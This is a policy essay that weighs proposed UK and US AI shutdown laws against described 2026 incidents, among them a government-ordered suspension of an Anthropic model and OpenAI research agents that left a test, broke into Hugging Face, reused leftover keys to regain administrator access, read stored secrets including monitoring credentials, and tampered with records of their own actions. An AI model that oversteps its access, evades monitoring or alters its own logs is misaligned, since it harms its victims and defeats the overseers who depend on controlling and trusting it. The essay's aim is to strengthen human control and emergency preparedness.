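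| Before restarting | No conditions | An incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The British clause defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. A minister could therefore act before the catastrophe, but only after an AI system had contributed to a breach or failure. The clause would apply whether the AI had acted on its own or a criminal had used it.

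The drills are the clause's greatest strength. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister and practise regularly, so officials could find out before an emergency whether a shutdown works.

The appeals are less well designed. Under Sobel's version, officials who close premises or turn off systems because they suspect an offence must give written reasons, and the company can ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that companies would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in court. But the text only requires notice of "the action taken", as soon as reasonably practicable, and does not expressly extend this right of appeal to the minister's original order. The Lords version also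 contains a drafting error, which Parliament could easily correct. Clement-Jones and Kidron inserted a subsection on prison sentences without renumbering the references after it, so the appeal clause now refers to the sentences instead of the enforcement powers.

Written evidence to the Commons committee on the bill had identified two gaps and described them as the bill's most important vulnerability. The bill did not require operators to be able to disable an autonomous system before a crisis, or to have a fallback. An operator without a fallback may keep a compromised system running because the alternative is a blackout. The amendments address the first gap but not the second, on which Montana's original bill was stronger.

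Kidron proposed a further clause setting "red lines" for AI products. Before anyone in the country could use a product, the company would have to demonstrate, among other things, that it could not evade human oversight or shutdown, and the government's AI Security Institute would have to approve it. The check would take place before an emergency, but nobody can yet reliably prove that a capable model would never resist shutdown, so the institute would have to either refuse such models or accept weak evidence.

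### Why ministers refused

Sobel argued that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts" and that Britain was unprepared. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote in a post quoted by Computer Weekly that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil.

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access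 would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligence built in the United States.

This is a strong objection to relying on a British switch for protection from every dangerous model in the world, but it is weaker when applied to the emergencies the amendments describe. If an AI system in a British data centre were attacking hospitals, shutting it down would help those hospitals even if the same model were running in another country.

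Other critics worried about depending on the switch. Kairinos, a commentator quoted by TechRound, said that if a system needs to be switched off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed", and that companies cannot rely on a government switch to manage their AI risks. That is often true, but people need a last resort because they miss warning signs. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

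A-Team Insight warned that unless operators know which services depend on which systems, the authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and cutting off unrelated services. The amendments let a minister shut down a single AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running, but the operator can do that only if it knows which machines the system is using. A drill would be a good way to check this.

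Ministers preferred to gather information. On October 19 they proposed their own amendment, intended to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticised what appears to be the same clause for giving the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers had also refused to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, while they explored narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

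California's delay in suspending Cruise suggests that ministers might not know when to use a shutdown power, so the power to inspect could be worth more. Even without the amendments, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers direct individual regulated companies for national security purposes, and they might be able to use such a direction to order a data centre to shut down. If so, the amendments would mainly add the equipment, the secure line and the drills. The government does not address these preparations in its stated objection.

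The Lords committee had already moved past the relevant part of the bill by the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), which starts at clause 37. A major vote on the bill was due on November 24, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants other countries to agree to guardrails, including that people can tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His office said the government would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the measures it listed did not include a shutdown power.

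## What the proposed shutdown powers would and would not stop

The Cabinet Office's claim that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" is true of only some AI systems. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models worldwide on the day it received a government order. In July OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every version of a model family that only its own staff could use. The effect of a shutdown order depends on where the model runs, who controls the machines and what the model has already done.

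### What has to stop

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that does nothing until somebody loads it onto computers and runs it. Staff can interrupt a running system at several points, but each interruption leaves something in place.

| Action | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| End inference | The model's output, including an agent's next step | Programs the agent has already started and passwords it has copied |
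| Revoke credentials | Access to the accounts those passwords or keys opened | The agent itself, which may hold other keys |
| Isolate machines | Traffic between those machines and the rest of the network | Anything the agent has placed elsewhere |
| Secure the weights | A restart from the copies that staff have locked or deleted | Copies that nobody has found |

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts the damage, from neutralization, which removes the threat. If operators restore service after containment alone, the danger returns. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI on July 19, when one of its internal models found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

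The table below applies the six conditions for a useful control to four kinds of AI system.

| Condition | Hosted by its developer | Agent on other companies' systems | Used only inside the developer | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular person holds the control | Developer's staff | Victim's staff, and the developer's once somebody identifies it | Developer's staff | A different person for each copy |
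| The holder notices the danger | Often, with help from users and researchers | The victim may, the developer may not | Only if the developer's own monitoring works | Often nobody does |
| There is time to act | Usually hours or days | Sometimes only minutes | Minutes to weeks | Varies |
| The control works | Yes, if it reaches partners' servers | Partly | Yes, if staff find every copy | Only on copies within reach |
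| Stopping is safer than continuing | Depends on who relies on the model | Usually | Almost always | Depends on how much else must stop |
| Wrongful use does little harm | No | Usually | Yes | No, if it shuts down networks |

### A model on its developer's servers

The export controls of June 2026 were in effect a real test of a government shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the government's letter as 5:21 pm on June 12. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, according to a source familiar with the company cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The company complied, so the control worked quickly.

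However, a developer may not run every copy of a hosted model. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and when the order ended, Anthropic restored its own service first and promised to re-enable the others as quickly as possible. A shutdown has to reach those partners too, and a drill that left them out would be weak evidence that it could.

Whether stopping Fable 5 made anyone safer is much less clear. With the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, the model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which an order to Anthropic would not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Nolan relays a report that officials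 suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though their evidence was unclear. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed very little danger, because an attacker could have switched to another model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have authorised this order, because nobody had identified any of the incidents the Act requires. The bill would not have prevented the order either, because it does not restrict the government's use of export controls. A government that found the bill's procedure too demanding could still use those controls instead.

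### An agent on other companies' systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did their damage on machines their developer did not control. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff stopped them there by closing the flaws the agents had used, revoking credentials and rebuilding the compromised machines. The staff did this without knowing which model the agents ran on.

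OpenAI could have ended inference, but it did not know that the agents were its own. Until it found out, a minister with full power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to send the order to. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found out on July 20, a week after the attack peaked. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. The companies made the connection after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

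Agents also work much faster than the procedures in either country's proposal. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. If they were spread evenly over the weekend of the attack, that was

*17,000 ÷ 48 ≈ 350 an hour.*

Even a perfect shutdown order that took two hours to write, deliver and carry out would have let through about 700 actions. The victim has to rely on its own defences against those.

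Several companies may each control part of an AI system's operation. OpenAI's agents routed some of their work through a customer's application at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and stored stolen data in an account at another service. Ending inference would have stopped the agents from planning new steps, but someone still had to close those accounts and replace the stolen keys.

Hugging Face's experience also shows that a control on AI can obstruct people defending against AI attacks. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. An order that shut down several hosted models during an attack could likewise stop many defenders at once from using those models to analyse it.

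### A model used only inside its developer

OpenAI (2026) describes the model behind most of the attack as a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI could end the model's inference, isolate its machines and lock its weights without asking anyone.

OpenAI made poor decisions about when to use those controls. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On July 5 OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, but it resumed the cybersecurity tests two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI had two weeks between the alarm and the break-in, compared with Knight Capital's 45 minutes,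 but made a similar mistake.

Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, the shutdown took time. According to its technical report, on July 20 OpenAI blocked the test from running. By July 23 it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more, little-used version from the same family. A company cannot promise a full shutdown unless it knows where all its copies are, and a drill might have revealed that OpenAI did not know this.

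Stopping an internal model usually disrupts the least. No hospital or power company relied on the prototype, so OpenAI would have lost only some research time if the stop had been a mistake. A legal duty to stop when in doubt is therefore easier to justify for an internal model than for a product with millions of users.

The AI Kill Switch Act is weakest on unreleased models. It applies only to companies that offer a large AI system to others, so a company that kept all its models to itself would be exempt. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might include an unreleased model if it cost enough to develop.

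The bill also excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left its controlled environment, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that "other structured testing" has no such requirement. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) presents the attack as support for the bill, but this exclusion means the attack might not count as an incident under it.

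Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reports. OpenAI says a configuration error at Irregular, an outside company that tests OpenAI's models, gave models access to the public internet during an evaluation.

The exclusion exists because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, and a duty to report every instance would discourage them from looking for it. But Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test and remove it as soon as a model reaches somebody else's computers.

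OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the choice made on June 27, because staff are now expected to stop the activity when they are uncertain. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests across the company, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers an alarm.

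The company estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate with hindsight, and it can drop its rule at any time. Still, a legal time limit modelled on that rule would do more to prevent a repeat than another power to order a shutdown.

### Copies that anyone can run

Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model. A developer can withdraw the file from its website, a hosting company can block downloads and a cloud company can stop customers from running the model, but none of these steps affects a copy on a private computer. They would not have stopped the copy of GLM-5.2 that helped Hugging Face's defenders, even if an attacker had been running it instead.

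The American bill leaves published weights for CISA to consider, whereas the British clause covers data centres, so a minister could order one to stop running a copy of a published model if somebody knew the copy was there. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that open models are hard to monitor because people can alter and run them with little oversight.

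Governments could also disable the infrastructure that all the copies need. The measures in Gruetzemacher's framework range from shutting down particular computing clusters and parts of the network to cutting the power supply. He expects the most extreme measures to affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, and would reserve them for cases where humanity might permanently lose control. A disconnected copy could still start again when the power came back.

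Most of the protection therefore has to come before publication, when the developer can still test the model and decide not to release it, or from the defences of likely targets. A shutdown law that claimed to cover downloaded copies would only appear to protect people. SB 1047 avoided giving that false assurance by exempting them.

### What happens to the people who depend on the model

Al Carns, a British MP whom Nolan quotes, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when the US government had it switched off. The harm was probably limited, since Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier and its other models stayed available. Access did not return until July 1. A shutdown of that length would do far more harm if the model had been running hospital schedules for a year.

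A substitute reduces this harm and also makes it easier to stop a dangerous system. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 hospitals rely on a model, that each day without it does one unit of harm at each hospital, and that a shutdown lasts five days. The shutdown then does

*200 × 5 × 1 = 1,000 units of harm.*

If the danger is real, continuing would do 5,000 units of harm. A shutdown would do 1,000, so the order is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20 percent. If every hospital has a substitute that prevents nine-tenths of the shutdown's harm, the threshold falls to 2 percent, and officials could act on a much weaker warning. Gruetzemacher also argues, without numbers, that authorities are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that society can cope with it.

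TechRepublic suggests that companies keep a second system that can take over immediately. Ideally it would come from a different developer, since one order or fault could affect all of a developer's models. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says some businesses already ask suppliers for a contractual right to stop an AI product. These contracts could let customers stop the product on their own systems without stopping it for everyone else.

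Partial measures can also help. Throttling, which slows a model down, works when the harm grows with the volume of output, such as when criminals use a model to write millions of fraudulent messages. It helps little when a single command could open a dam. A company can also use an earlier version for particular requests only. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, which restricts the dangerous capability and lets most users keep working.

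Bhargava expects opposition to the bill because the shutdown capability is costly to build. That cost is probably modest for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue from a system, at least compared with the cost to its customers if someone shuts the system down without a fallback.

### Wrongful orders and stolen switches

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes. Before the June order, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied any connection to the earlier dispute and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

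Outsiders could not judge between these accounts, partly because the letter gave no details of the security concern. DHInsights notes that existing law lets the government switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users at a few hours' notice. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

The bill's list of incidents and its right to go to court would improve on the June procedure. But the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a court with no deadline could easily take longer. A better rule would let an order take effect at once and expire after, say, seven days unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it. Officials could then act in an emergency without being able to keep a rival or critic offline for months.

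A switch that can stop a model used by thousands of hospitals would also be a valuable target for a hostile state or a blackmailer. OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An intruder with that kind of access might operate a shutdown tool or disable it. The tool should therefore have its own credentials, kept apart from the systems it controls, and a full shutdown should require two people.

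Gruetzemacher recommends that a system disconnect if someone tampers with its shutdown mechanism. This prevents a rogue model from gaining anything by breaking its own switch, but it lets an attacker cause an outage by breaking the switch. Disconnection is the right default for an internal research model, but a hospital's system should switch to a substitute model, because an attacker could otherwise do as much harm with the safety mechanism as with the original model.

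Wrongful stops can also be automatic. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash, for accidents in which systems interact too quickly for people to follow. For a system that is actively resisting its operators, he prefers increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level. The distinction is useful for planning but may be hard to apply in the first hour of an incident. OpenAI's agents were only trying to do well on a test, yet they tampered with the records of their own actions. A company in that position should probably let the automatic breaker stop its own model first and classify the incident afterwards.

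### Measures that work before an emergency

A performance standard could prevent some of the incidents that a shutdown power is meant to end. Car regulators have long tested how quickly a vehicle stops, and AI regulators could test how long a developer takes to shut down every running copy of a model after an alarm. They could also require test environments to be able to contain models with advanced hacking skills. Such standards would apply to internal models as easily as to products, and companies would be tested before anyone was hurt.

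Staged permission is another option. NHTSA lets Zoox expand its service under terms the agency can tighten, and an AI developer could similarly start with a few trusted users or limited internet access. A US executive order of June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary version, asking developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to others, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

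Fable 5 shows the limits of testing before release. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private companies helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, yet three days after release the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict it. Officials would have had a less drastic option if they could have narrowed the model's permission, for example by withdrawing one capability. Any scheme tied to release would also miss models that developers never release.

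Faster reporting would help identify the developer. Hugging Face told law enforcement agencies about the attack, while OpenAI had records of agents reaching the internet. A single agency that received both accounts within a day might have matched them before July 20. Even if the June 27 alarm had counted as an incident, the bill's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 12, in the middle of the attack, to report it.

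Companies and officials also need to agree on what to report. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control," although the term already appears in laws and company policies. A list of observable events would be easier to apply than the bill's test of whether a system pursued an unintended goal. The list might include a model reaching the internet without permission or using credentials nobody gave it.

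Rehearsals are the easiest way to find out whether a shutdown would work. Somani and colleagues want developers to set rules for escalating an alarm and to practise them regularly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, RAND runs exercises that simulate senior officials meeting to advise on an AI crisis. These exercises practise the decision to act, but only a drill at the company can show whether its staff can find and stop every copy of a system.

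### What separates a working mandate from theater

An effective mandate would cover the models that are least disruptive to stop and hardest for outsiders to monitor, and it would require companies to prove that they can shut them down. It would also protect people who depend on a model and limit how long officials could keep it offline without a judge's approval. The American bill and the House of Lords version of the British clause each have some of these features.

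| Feature | AI Kill Switch Act | British clause |
|---|---|---|
| Covers internal models | Unclear, and not if the company offers nothing to others | Yes, if they run in a British data centre |
| Covers harm that starts in a test | Doubtful | Yes, if it meets the general grounds |
| Requires staff to stop when in doubt | No | No |
| Requires drills | No | Yes |
| Requires a switch that works against a resisting model | Not stated | Not stated |
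| Allows a narrower stop | Yes, down to a single account | Yes, one AI system at a time |
| Ensures that users have a fallback | CISA must consider it | No |
| Protects the channel for orders | Not stated | Yes, a secure line to the minister |
| Gives a court review of the order | Yes, with no deadline | Not expressly |
| Sets conditions for restarting | No | Yes |

The British clause is closer to a working mandate because its drills would expose many of the other weaknesses, but it depends on ministers who have rejected the idea.

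The American bill would create a real duty, but without drills nobody could tell whether a company's shutdown switch works or the company just has a well-written procedure. The switch would probably work for hosted models anyway, since Anthropic carried out a shutdown in an evening without such a law. For internal models, the bill could make the public feel more protected than its text justifies.

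Older proposals contain some of the missing provisions. SB 1047 would have covered unreleased models, because its shutdown duty began before training. Montana's original bill required a tested fallback.

CISA could extend the definition of a covered company to include companies that use large models only internally. But it cannot redefine an incident, so only Congress can make the emergency power clearly apply to a model that escapes from a test.
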